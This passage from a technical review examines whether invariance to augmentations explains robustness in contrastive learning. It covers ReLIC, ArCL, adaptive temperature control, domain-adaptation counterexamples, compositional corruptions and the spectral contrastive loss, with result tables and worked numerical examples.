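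Foster and colleagues also propose a method that does not change training. At test time, the encoder processes many randomly altered copies of an image, and the classifier receives the average of their vectors. With 40 copies, this feature averaging added another 6.5 points for the ResNet-18 and 5.5 for the ResNet-50, several times the gain from the penalty. They prove that, for a fixed linear classifier, averaging more copies cannot raise the expected loss. This is because the loss is convex, so the loss at the average vector is at most the average of the losses at the separate vectors.

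Averaging $M$ copies makes the representation more invariant in the sense that it divides the variance between random draws by $M$. But if an image is already dark when it reaches the system, all 40 copies start from the dark version, and their average may still be far from where it should be. The large gains came on ordinary test images, where averaging probably helps much as an ensemble of classifiers does.

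### Making predictions agree across augmentations

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, assume a causal model in which content and style vary independently and only content determines the label. They use augmentations to simulate changes in style. Their method, ReLIC, treats telling individual images apart as the finest possible classification task. They prove that if the representation's predictions in this task do not depend on style, its predictions in coarser tasks, such as naming the species, do not either. This guarantee covers all style changes only if the predictions in the first task are invariant to all of them, and augmentations imitate only some.

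ReLIC adds a penalty to the contrastive loss when the same image yields different predictions under different augmentations. Suppose the softmax in InfoNCE gives the true partner a probability of 0.7 and two negatives 0.2 and 0.1 under one pair of augmentations, but 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 under another. InfoNCE has the same value in both cases because it depends only on the 0.7. ReLIC also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is about 0.07 here.

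Mitrovic and colleagues tested the encoders on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, using a linear classifier trained on clean ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The corruption error in the table is a model's error rate as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Corruption error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
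|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with BYOL's architecture | 74.8% | 70.8 | 76.2% |

ReLIC is only one point more accurate than SimCLR on clean images but has a far lower corruption error. Its advantage over BYOL in corruption error is much smaller. BYOL, a non-contrastive method, trains a network to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself produces for another augmented version of the same image. Mitrovic and colleagues note that BYOL's objective resembles one form of ReLIC's penalty. If BYOL already enforces much of the same invariance, the invariance account would predict a small margin.

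The comparison with SimCLR does not isolate the effect of ReLIC's invariance penalty. ReLIC also used a four-layer projection head, chosen after a search over head sizes, and its augmentations included solarisation (inverting bright pixels), which the ReLIC paper does not list among SimCLR's augmentations. Isolating the effect would require running ReLIC's set-up without the penalty.

In this comparison, Mitrovic and colleagues measured how far apart the class averages lie relative to the spread within each class, not invariance. The ratio was much higher for ReLIC than for SimCLR. That is evidence of tighter or better separated classes, which would also account for the robustness under the clustering explanation.

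The results for individual corruptions give another reason to doubt that the penalty works only by strengthening invariance to the augmentations. Compared with SimCLR, ReLIC reduced corruption error most on pixelation (by 19.7 points) and JPEG compression (15.8), neither of which was a training augmentation. On contrast, which was one, the reduction was 7.1 points. Invariance to the augmentations alone would lead one to expect roughly the opposite pattern, though SimCLR's low error on contrast also left less room for improvement. On ImageNet-R, an ordinary supervised network had an error of 63.9%, well below that of every method in the table. Paintings and origami are very different from anything the training augmentations produce, so it isn't surprising that a penalty based on those augmentations did not close the gap.

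### From the average pair to the worst

Ordinary contrastive training pulls augmented versions of an image together on average, so a few pairs can remain badly aligned even when the average is good. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with inputs made of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The class depends only on the sign of $x_1$, and augmentation multiplies $x_2$ by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If an encoder outputs $x_1 + 0.05\,x_2$, the average squared distance between two augmented copies is only 0.005. But when the multiplier is 20, the second term becomes as large as the first and the classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. A standard normal variable practically never reaches 20, so the example proves that failures are possible despite a small average distance, but not that they are common.

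ArCL generates several augmented versions of each image and uses the two with the least similar representations as the positive pair. It therefore trains on more augmented images than SimCLR, which could help by itself. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained a control that used the same number of versions but averaged the similarity over all pairs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four versions per image.

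| Data for the linear classifier | SimCLR | Average over pairs | Worst pair (ArCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 88.81% | 89.97% | 90.20% |
| Greyscale | 88.62% | 88.90% | 89.97% |
| Random crops | 86.27% | 86.34% | 88.06% |
| Horizontal flips | 88.96% | 88.72% | 90.48% |
| Colour changes | 88.56% | 88.65% | 89.91% |
| Greyscale and colour changes | 88.37% | 88.44% | 89.59% |

The worst pair scores 0.2 points higher than the control on original images and 1.1 to 1.8 points higher on altered ones. The control rules out the extra images as the cause of this gain. The gain appears specific to shifted data, but that depends on the control's 89.97% on original images, which looks too high. Flipping a photograph hardly changes it, and the other two methods do slightly better on flipped images than on originals, yet the control does more than a point worse. On CIFAR-100, the worst pair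 beat the control by 1.0 point on original images and by 0.8 to 1.8 on altered ones, so the benefit there was not specific to the shift.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the worst-aligned pairs moved closer. They also trained a new linear classifier on each altered dataset, so the results show how useful the representation remains once a classifier has adapted to the change, not whether an existing classifier would still work. In a larger experiment that started from an ImageNet encoder trained with MoCo, they compared using the worst of three versions with the averaged control. Using the worst version raised average accuracy on nine other datasets from 72.8% to 74.2% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 69.8%.

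One test used a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general. Each image stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or an aeroplane. During pre-training the digit and the vehicle always matched, so the encoder could tell many images apart by either. The linear classifier then had to name the vehicle in images with random digits. SimCLR reached 85.6%, ArCL with six versions 88.4%, and the averaged control 85.8%. The vehicle was therefore easier to read from ArCL's representation, but nobody tested whether that representation ignored the digit.

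Adversarial contrastive pre-training applies the same worst-case idea to adversarial perturbations. For each image, training searches for the tiny pixel change that most raises the contrastive loss, then adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the altered image. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this work from their own, which concerns shifts between datasets, and cite two examples from 2020: Minseon Kim and colleagues' *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* and Ziyu Jiang and colleagues' *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

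Their mathematics nevertheless helps explain what such training can achieve. They bound how much a linear classifier's loss can differ between two transformed versions of the data, using the average distance between the two versions' representations multiplied by the size of the classifier's weights. The same reasoning applies if the transformations are tiny pixel changes chosen separately for each image. The loss under attack is then at most the loss on clean images plus a term that grows with both the largest shift in the representation and the size of the weights.

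Pulling positive pairs together reduces how far an attack moves the representation. The size of the classifier's weights depends on how far apart the classes lie, and that depends on the other half of the objective, which spreads representations out. Suppose two class averages lie 0.5 apart and the classifier must turn that gap into a difference of 1 in its output. It must then multiply distances by 2, so an attack that moves the vector by 0.1 can move the output by 0.2. If the averages lie 1.25 apart, the same attack moves the output by at most 0.08. So even in the setting that seems to favor the invariance account, invariance explains only part of the bound.

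### Removing the domain

*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses domain labels because nobody knows which augmentation would turn one hospital's scans into another's. The encoder can tell a red anchor digit from blue negatives by colour alone, but if the negatives are also red, it must use shape.

Their method therefore pushes harder against negatives from the anchor's domain. A linear classifier estimates the probability $w_j$ that negative $j$ shares the anchor's domain, and with $N$ domains that negative gets its own temperature,

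$$\tau_j = \tau_0 + \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - w_j\right),$$

subject to a minimum. With two domains, $\tau_0 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a negative that almost certainly shares the domain ($w_j = 0.9$) gets a temperature of 0.1, and one that almost certainly doesn't ($w_j = 0.1$) gets 0.3. If both have a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor, the first receives a push more than 160 times as strong. Once the classifier can no longer tell the domains apart, all the temperatures equal $\tau_0$ and the method becomes ordinary InfoNCE.

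Lewis and colleagues trained encoders on red and blue handwritten 3s and 5s and tested them on green ones. The last column of the table gives a linear classifier's accuracy at telling red digits from blue ones using the representation, where 50% is chance. MMD and DANN are established techniques for matching the distributions of representations across domains.

| Method | Green digits, 1% of labels | Green digits, all labels | Red and blue digits, 1% of labels | Telling red from blue |
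|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive | 78.4% | 71.6% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| Same-domain negatives only | 72.8% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| MMD penalty | 68.8% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| DANN | 70.0% | 76.4% | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Adaptive temperature (better variant at 1%) | 81.9% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 52.0% |
| Colour changes as augmentation | 97.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 49.0% |

With 1% of the labels (69 digits), the adaptive method performed best among those that don't use colour augmentation, and it also removed much of the domain information. But three other methods that removed domain information did worse than standard training on green digits with 1% of the labels, and better with all of them. Standard training got worse on green digits as labels increased, perhaps because a classifier with more examples can pick up details that hold only for red and blue. Whether removing domain information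 helps therefore depends on the number of labels.

This study measured invariance, but only between the two training domains. With either same-domain negatives or colour augmentation, a linear classifier could not tell red from blue, but the two methods differed by 25 points on green digits with 1% of the labels. Colour augmentation shows the encoder many more hues, so it can make the encoder invariant to green as well, which the last column does not measure. The adaptive method also changes how strongly training concentrates on difficult negatives. With 1% of the labels, it gained more on the familiar colours (6.5 points) than on green (3.5), which looks more like a better representation overall than an especially robust one.

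The most striking result comes from data in which every red digit had exactly the same red and every blue digit the same blue. With one variant of the method, domain prediction was at chance (50.2%) and digit accuracy on the familiar colours was 97.4%. On green digits, accuracy fell to 46.7%, slightly below guessing. This is probably because a pure green digit on a black background appears only in the image's green channel, which was zero in every training image, so the encoder could not have learned how to use it.

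### Too much invariance, or the wrong kind

Foster and colleagues also varied the strength of their penalty, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of invariance. They used Spirograph, a set of computer-drawn curves with ten generating factors, and trained a linear model to recover four of them from the representation. As the penalty grew, the representation varied less with the other six factors. The error on the four tasks fell until the penalty weight reached about 0.001, then rose fairly gently.

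The six penalised factors were irrelevant to the task by construction, so perfect invariance to them should not have hurt performance. This makes the result hard to explain in the usual way, as the encoder discarding the factors it was trained to ignore when the task needs them. A strong penalty must also have damaged the encoding of the other factors. Higher measured invariance therefore does not guarantee better results, even when the 
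penalised factors are irrelevant to the task.

It is harder to say what a model should be invariant to on natural images. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to MoCo's augmentations on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting an image's rotation fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, so the representation had become less sensitive to rotation. Object recognition accuracy also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

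In another run, Xiao and colleagues gave both views of each image the same rotation. The loss then no longer pulled different orientations together, but the probe still reached only 45.5%, and object recognition fell further, to 78.1%. They take this as a sign that the harm from adding an augmentation is hard to undo by adjusting the input images. The result also suggests that most of the drop in sensitivity came from training on rotated images, and little from pulling positive pairs together.

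Their own method, LooC, gives the encoder several projection heads. One learns to ignore all the augmentations, and another learns to distinguish rotations of the same image but ignore the other augmentations. With the rotation head, accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, rose from MoCo's 29.2% to 34.2%. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C fell from 48.2% to 42.7%, with losses of five to seven points each for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A version that used texture randomisation instead of rotation gained three points on ImageNet-C but only one on ObjectNet.

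LooC handled objects at unusual angles better than plain MoCo did, but it was designed to keep information about rotation in the shared encoder. The probe identified the rotation correctly 65.2% of the time, more often than with plain MoCo. These results therefore don't show that rotation invariance helps with unusual angles and hurts with corruptions.

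## Experiments in which invariance and robustness come apart

Lewis and colleagues' encoder was invariant to the difference between red and blue but failed on green digits, which were not in its training data. A perfectly invariant encoder can also fail on a new domain when unlabelled examples of that domain are available throughout training.

Many methods for domain adaptation work by matching distributions. They take labelled inputs from a source domain and unlabelled inputs from a target domain, and adjust the encoder until the two sets of representations have the same distribution. A classifier that works on the source should then work on the target too, because nothing in the representation reveals the domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which this reasoning fails completely.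 (This is Han Zhao's group, not the team behind ArCL.)

### Matching two domains the wrong way round

Each input in the example is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −0.5, otherwise to class 0. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1.5, otherwise to class 0. A simple rule that assigns class 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and class 0 to all others classifies both domains perfectly.

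Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no test on the representations can distinguish them. But each class is now at opposite ends of the interval in the two domains. The source input −0.2, which belongs to class 1, and the target input 1.8, which belongs to class 0, both become 0.8. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one wrong. The same is true at every other value, so the error rates on the two domains always add up to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source misclassifies every target input.

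Invariance lowers accuracy on the target here. A classifier that used the raw numbers and learned only the source threshold of −0.5 would put every target input in class 1 and be right half the time.

A small change to the encoder fixes the problem in this example. Suppose it still adds 1 to source inputs but maps each target input $x$ to $2 - x$. The two distributions still match, but class 1 now lies above 0.5 in both domains, so one classifier works for both. The original and modified encoders both achieve perfect source accuracy and perfect distribution matching, so training on those two criteria could produce either.

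A contrastive loss could distinguish the two encoders if it paired −0.2 with a target input of the same class, such as 1.2. The first encoder would place the pair at 0.8 and 0.2, and the second would place both at 0.8. The counterexample therefore applies most directly to methods such as DANN and MMD, which match whole distributions. It applies to a contrastive loss only where the pairs fail to connect the domains correctly. This will often happen with a really new domain, because connecting the domains requires either target labels or the same object recorded under both conditions.

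Zhao and colleagues also prove that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the distance between the two distributions, and the disagreement between the correct labelling rules of the two domains. In the counterexample, these terms are 0, 0 and 1 when measured after the encoder. Adaptation methods reduce the first two, but nobody can compute the third without target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), written at the same time, similarly argues that matching the domains can introduce an error that cannot be observed.

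Another way to fail involves class proportions. Suppose half of the source inputs belong to class 1 but 90% of the target inputs do. If the representations have identical distributions, any classifier predicts class 1 equally often in both domains. One with no source errors predicts it half the time, so it must get at least 40% of the target inputs wrong. The general theorem is

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{representations}}\right)^2,$$

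where the $\varepsilon$'s are the two error rates and each $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For the proportions above it guarantees a combined error of only about 0.07, so it is loose, but it also covers domains that match imperfectly.

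Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect by training DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class proportions. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. One would expect this pattern from the theorem, but the plots show accuracy, not invariance, and over-training could lower target accuracy for other reasons.

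*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example where matching the domains' distributions does worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the source domain solves the problem. Matching the distributions separately within each class does not fix the method. In a second example from the paper, one rule on the raw input works in both domains, but class-by-class matching would reject the raw input as a representation.

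### From single corruptions to compositions

Mason and colleagues tested invariance with pairs made from one image under two corruptions, so it is clear which inputs belong together. An encoder cannot satisfy their loss by matching inputs from one training domain to the wrong inputs in another. If invariance across those domains is enough for robustness, the encoder should be robust in this experiment.

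They trained networks on seven domains, one of clean images and six of images with a single corruption: altered contrast, Gaussian blur, random bad pixels, inverted brightness, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on images with two to six of these corruptions applied in sequence. Because the order can change the result, as when an image is blurred before or after noise is added, they sampled orderings, which gave 160 test domains. They repeated the experiment on EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub, with a different network for each.

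Ordinary training minimised the classification loss on all seven domains together, and contrastive training added the contrastive term to that loss. Both versions of an image received the same crop and flip, to keep other differences out of the pairs.

The third approach was a modular network. Mason and colleagues first trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each corruption, they then trained a module, which is an extra set of layers inserted at a chosen depth. The module transforms the activations of a corrupted image so that its final representation matches that of the clean image. A test image with inverted brightness and blur passes through the inversion and blur modules.

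The pattern for the two unmodular approaches was similar on all three datasets:

| Corruptions applied | Test domains | Accuracy of ordinary and contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 7 (the training domains) | Near the ceiling |
| Two | 30 | Far above chance, but always below the ceiling |
| Three | 40 | Lower, still fairly good |
| Four | 30 | Often low |
| Five | 30 | Rarely above chance |
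| Six | 30 | Rarely above chance |

Much of the decline is unavoidable because each added corruption makes the image harder to recognise. But inverting an image and rotating it by 90 degrees destroys no information, and neither approach reached the ceiling on any composition of two corruptions.

Contrastive training improved only slightly on ordinary training, and the gain was most noticeable on CIFAR-10. The modular network had the highest mean accuracy in every case except FaceScrub with two corruptions, where contrastive training was marginally better.

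The contrastive term could make the encoder invariant on the training domains and still help so little on combinations of them. Let $g$ be the encoder, $b$ blur and $r$ rotation. Training pushes $g(b(x))$ and $g(r(x))$ towards $g(x)$ for clean images $x$. Ideally, the representation of a blurred and then rotated image, $g(r(b(x)))$, would also equal $g(x)$. That would follow if rotation left the representation unchanged for blurred images too, but the training set contains no rotated blurred images, so no pair enforces this, and the encoder may or may not extend its invariance to them.

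### Two scores for two kinds of invariance

Mason and colleagues measured whether it did, by adapting the per-neuron scores of Madan and colleagues. For a given composition, they took each neuron's average activation for every class under the corruptions involved, on clean images and under the composition itself, and rescaled these averages to lie between 0 and 1. The neuron's preferred class is the one with the highest total over the training domains. Let $a_1,\ldots,a_E$ be the activations for that class in the relevant training domains and $a_c$ the activation under the composition. The two scores are

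$$I_{\text{elemental}} = 1 - \left(\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i\right), \qquad I_{\text{composition}} = 1 - \min_i \left|a_i - a_c\right|.$$

The elemental score is high if the neuron responds similarly to clean images and to images with each single corruption. The composition score is high if the neuron responds to images with the composed corruptions much as it does to images from at least one training domain.

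One neuron from a CIFAR-10 network serves as a worked example for the composition of contrast and blur. Its activations are 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 with altered contrast and 0.955 with blur, so its elemental score is 1 − (1.000 − 0.955) = 0.955. Under both corruptions together, the activation drops to 0.638. The closest training value is 0.955, so the composition score is 1 − (0.955 − 0.638) = 0.683. The neuron is almost invariant to either corruption alone but clearly sensitive to the two combined.

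For each composition, they took the median of each score over all active neurons in the penultimate layer and compared it with accuracy. On EMNIST, accuracy on compositions had a strong positive correlation with the composition score but no meaningful correlation with the elemental score. The two scores were only weakly related, and for the modular network the relation was negative on EMNIST but not on the other datasets. On some compositions, the modular network had a lower elemental score than the other two methods but higher accuracy than either reached on any composition.

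The exception was CIFAR-10, where the elemental score correlated with accuracy under ordinary training. Contrastive training made the CIFAR-10 representations slightly more invariant, and the correlation disappeared.

As with Madan and colleagues' scores, the strong correlation for the composition score is not very surprising, and Mason and colleagues say they expected it. It does show that invariance to the test conditions goes with accuracy under those conditions, as the invariance account requires. The earlier step is the one that failed, since invariance to the training conditions did not reliably produce invariance to the test conditions.

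So these experiments count only against the claim that making a network invariant across its training domains is enough to make it robust to new ones. They don't settle whether a network invariant to compositions would be robust to them, though that seems very likely.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The contrastive term raised measured elemental invariance, its intended target, only a little above the level of ordinary training. A small gain in accuracy is therefore roughly what we would expect under the invariance account too. Mason and colleagues suggest that the increase in invariance was small because of how they chose settings. They tuned on the training domains, where a heavy contrastive weight lowers accuracy, so the procedure favoured light weights.

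Sakai and colleagues' invariance loss gave larger gains than Mason and colleagues', but their way of choosing settings, though less realistic, was better suited to showing what strong invariance can do. Their test was also easier, because they held out only combinations of category and condition, whereas Mason and colleagues held out the conditions themselves. The difference in pairs may matter most for the rival explanations. Sakai and colleagues pulled together any two images of a class, while Mason and colleagues pulled together only versions of one image. This purer invariance loss had a weaker effect, as one would expect if tighter classes produced much of the gain in the earlier study, but the studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint.

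Each point in the correlations is one composition, so they compare easy compositions with difficult ones for a given method, not more invariant networks with less invariant ones. Swirl and rotation might have a low elemental score and also happen to produce a legible composition, but this would not show what happens when training raises the score. A better test would train many networks with different contrastive weights and plot each one's accuracy on a fixed set of compositions against its elemental score.

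The median might also stay the same if a contrastive term made a fifth of the layer much more invariant, whereas the upper 20th percentile, which Sakai and colleagues used, would show the change.

The modular network's modules also train with a contrastive loss meant to make corrupted and clean images look alike to the classifier, so the network's success does not show that something other than invariance is better. It differs from the ordinary and contrastive networks in that each module handles one corruption and the network receives information about which corruptions are present in every test image. A fair comparison would give the other networks this information too. The paper's title claims that modularity trumps invariance, which is more than this design supports.

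The modular results also vary a lot between training runs. Mason and colleagues trained everything with three random seeds and chose the one they considered most instructive for the main figures. With another seed, the modular network did better on some compositions (CIFAR-10 with five corruptions) and substantially worse on FaceScrub, mainly because the procedure placed the modules differently. The correlations were broadly consistent across seeds, so the finding about elemental invariance is better supported than the ranking of the methods.

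Another of their experiments suggests that the low accuracies can be improved. They trained a separate network to undo each corruption and restore the clean image, then chained the networks together. The chain did relatively poorly when there were two or three corruptions but often beat every other method when there were more.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) tested compositional generalisation on a larger scale, training more than 5,000 supervised image models, but did not repeat the corruption experiment. Its proposed design, which gives each attribute some weights of its own alongside a shared network, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. It did so with 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for networks that share nothing. This is consistent with Mason and colleagues' view that structure in the network helps with new combinations, but the study didn't test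 whether a contrastive loss would have helped as much.

### Large differences in invariance, small differences in accuracy

*Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite mismatch, in which invariance changed a great deal and accuracy much less. It used a simpler loss, the squared distance between a network's outputs for an image and for an altered copy, added to the classification loss. Like Sakai and colleagues' invariance loss, this consistency loss only pulls the two versions of an image together, but it acts on the scores that the network assigns to the classes.

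The experiments compared training with and without the penalty under two augmentation schemes. The extreme scheme adds one strongly altered copy of each image, such as one rotated by 60 degrees. The worst-case scheme searches a set of alterations, such as rotations by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and trains on whichever gives the highest loss.

The invariance test takes all images of one digit, makes every altered version of each, and finds each version's nearest neighbours in the network's output. The score is the share of those neighbours that come from the same original image. With five rotations, a version whose five nearest neighbours include three from the same original scores 0.6. The lowest possible score is 0.2 for the five rotations and 0.17 for the brightness set, which has six versions, including negatives. In the table of MNIST results, an image counts as correct only if the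 network classifies every altered version correctly.

| Training | Rotation: accuracy | Rotation: invariance | Brightness: accuracy | Brightness: invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 28.9% | 0.21 | 26.0% | 0.21 |
| Extreme copy | 93.6% | 0.58 | 95.4% | 0.38 |
| Extreme copy, with penalty | 95.3% | 0.65 | 97.4% | 0.41 |
| Worst case | 94.0% | 0.64 | 80.8% | 0.38 |
| Worst case, with penalty | 98.8% | 0.93 | 98.9% | 0.89 |

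For brightness, the network in the last row has more than twice the invariance score of the network trained with the penalty on extreme copies, but is only 1.5 points more accurate. The two networks trained without the penalty have almost the same invariance score, about 0.38, but differ in accuracy by more than 14 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty clearly teaches invariance, but that there is no clear evidence that it affects worst-case accuracy.

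That conclusion understates their results. MNIST is so easy that accuracy has little room to rise, and in the worst-case scheme for rotation the penalty cut the error rate from 6.0% to 1.2%. In the rotation column, all five networks rank in the same order by accuracy as by invariance. However, they tried nine penalty strengths and kept the one with the best worst-case accuracy, which somewhat favours the penalised networks.

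The invariance test is also more demanding than classification. A rotated 7 may land closer to another person's 7 than to its own upright version, which lowers the invariance score but leaves the prediction correct. Pulling all the 7s into a tight cluster could also lower the score, since the versions of one image would become harder to distinguish from the other 7s. By Madan and colleagues' measure, the same tightening would count as greater invariance. Whether invariance and accuracy diverge therefore depends partly on how invariance is measured.

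On harder data, the penalty also helped with alterations not used in training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a larger network, the augmented networks trained only on clockwise rotations of up to 60 degrees, and the test added four counterclockwise angles. The figures below average the published accuracies over each group of angles.

| Training | Upright images | All five angles in the training range | Four angles outside it |
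|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 83.6% | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| Extreme copy | 81.2% | 72.2% | 39.4% |
| Extreme copy, with penalty | 84.9% | 80.3% | 49.4% |
| Worst case | 74.7% | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| Worst case, with penalty | 87.1% | 88.3% | 49.7% |

Augmentation alone barely improved accuracy at the unfamiliar angles, and the penalty added 10 points or more. In the worst-case scheme, the penalty raised accuracy on upright images even more, by 12.4 points, so the network seems to have improved generally. With extreme copies, the penalty added 3.6 points on upright images and 10 at unfamiliar angles, which is better evidence that the network learned something about rotation that carried over to new angles. Wang and colleagues did not report invariance at the unfamiliar angles, which would be needed to link the accuracy gains there to invariance.

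The penalty helped less as the test images moved further from the augmentations. Models were trained on ImageNet photographs with altered brightness and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same classes. The penalty raised accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1% with extreme copies and from 14.3% to 14.9% in the worst-case scheme. Enforcing invariance to brightness helped little on sketches, much as enforcing invariance to single corruptions helped little on five corruptions at once.

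### The altered inputs or the loss

When researchers add a contrastive or consistency term along with new augmentations, the network also trains on new inputs. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) separates the term from the augmentations in a benchmark of ten network designs that classify point clouds, the sets of points in space that a lidar scanner produces. Training with an invariance loss on altered views of the objects improved accuracy when part of an object's surface was missing, either because something blocked it or because the test imitated a lidar scan. It did not improve accuracy on rotation and random noise, which were already easy and were among the training alterations.

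Training on the same views without the loss produced both gains. It also lowered accuracy on rotation, shear and distortion by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.3 points with the loss. The altered inputs therefore produced the new robustness, while the loss limited the drop in accuracy on other changes. Mason and colleagues also trained their ordinary networks on all seven domains, like the networks with the invariance term, and there too the term added little.

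## Keeping class and domain in separate directions

A classifier can work on a new domain even if the representation shows which domain an image comes from. Suppose an encoder describes every picture with two numbers. One is high for clocks and low for butterflies, and the other is high for sketches and low for photographs. A linear classifier trained on sketches will use the class number, because the domain number is the same for every sketch and can't distinguish clocks from butterflies. On photographs the domain number changes, but the classifier gives it no weight, so its answers stay correct.

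Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, argue that contrastive pre-training produces representations that keep class and domain in roughly separate directions. They study domain adaptation, in which the encoder trains on unlabelled images from both the source and target domains, and the classifier then trains only on labelled source images. The loss does not refer to domains, so their explanation depends on which images the augmentations link.

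### The augmentation graph and the spectral loss

The mathematics comes from *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines an augmentation graph whose nodes are all possible augmented pictures, not just those from the training set. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the edge between pictures $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that the two arise as a positive pair. Crops of two similar bulldogs may share an edge, while a crop of a husky and a crop of a cat almost never do. A graph of the training set alone would have almost no edges between different photographs, because two photographs in a real dataset hardly ever yield the same crop.

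They also propose a loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ form a positive pair, and $x^-$ is an independent random image. The loss falls when positive pairs have a large inner product and rises when random pairs have an inner product far from zero. It pushes negatives away using an average of squared inner products, whereas InfoNCE uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

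Minimising this loss amounts to compressing the graph. Let $w_x$ be the total weight of the edges at $x$, and write the graph as a matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. Now approximate each entry by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\,f(x)^\top f(x')$. The squared error of one entry is

$$\frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_x w_{x'}} - 2\,w_{xx'}\,f(x)^\top f(x') + w_x w_{x'}\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

The leading term doesn't depend on the encoder. The other terms, summed over all pairs, equal the loss, because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing a positive pair and $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing the two pictures independently. An encoder with $k$ outputs can only produce an approximation of rank at most $k$. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best such approximation keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

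Each eigenvector is a feature, a list with one number for each picture. Its eigenvalue measures how closely positive pairs agree on that feature. The encoder can represent $k$ features, and if the network is flexible enough to reach the loss's minimum, it learns the $k$ on which positive pairs agree most.

### Four images

Shen and colleagues illustrate the argument with four inputs: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Suppose augmentation leaves an image unchanged with probability 0.6, changes only its domain with probability 0.2, only its class with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.05. These probabilities represent how often augmented images become ambiguous, since no crop literally turns a clock into a butterfly. The crops can be as small as 8% of the picture, which can obscure the class, and colour changes can make a photograph look more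 like a drawing.

A positive pair consists of two augmentations of one original. Their classes match in 68% of pairs, because either both keep the class of the original (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both change it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The same calculation gives 62.5% for domain. Four images give four independent features, and each feature's eigenvalue is the share of pairs that match on it minus the share that differ.

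| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Pairs that agree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 100% | 1 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 68% | 0.36 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 54.5% | 0.09 |

With three outputs, the encoder that minimises the loss keeps the constant, class and domain features and discards the mixed one. The constant is 1 for every image. The other two outputs place the clock sketch at (0.6, 0.5), the butterfly sketch at (−0.6, 0.5), the clock photo at (0.6, −0.5) and the butterfly photo at (−0.6, −0.5). The first coordinate gives the class and the second gives the domain. A classifier trained on the two sketches learns that a positive first coordinate means a clock, and it classifies both photos correctly. Another classifier could identify the domain from the second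 coordinate without error.

With only two outputs, the encoder would drop the domain feature, and the clock sketch and clock photo would have the same representation. The representation would then be invariant to domain, but the classifier trained on sketches would transfer to photos exactly as well as before. So the size of the representation can determine whether the same loss on the same data produces invariance.

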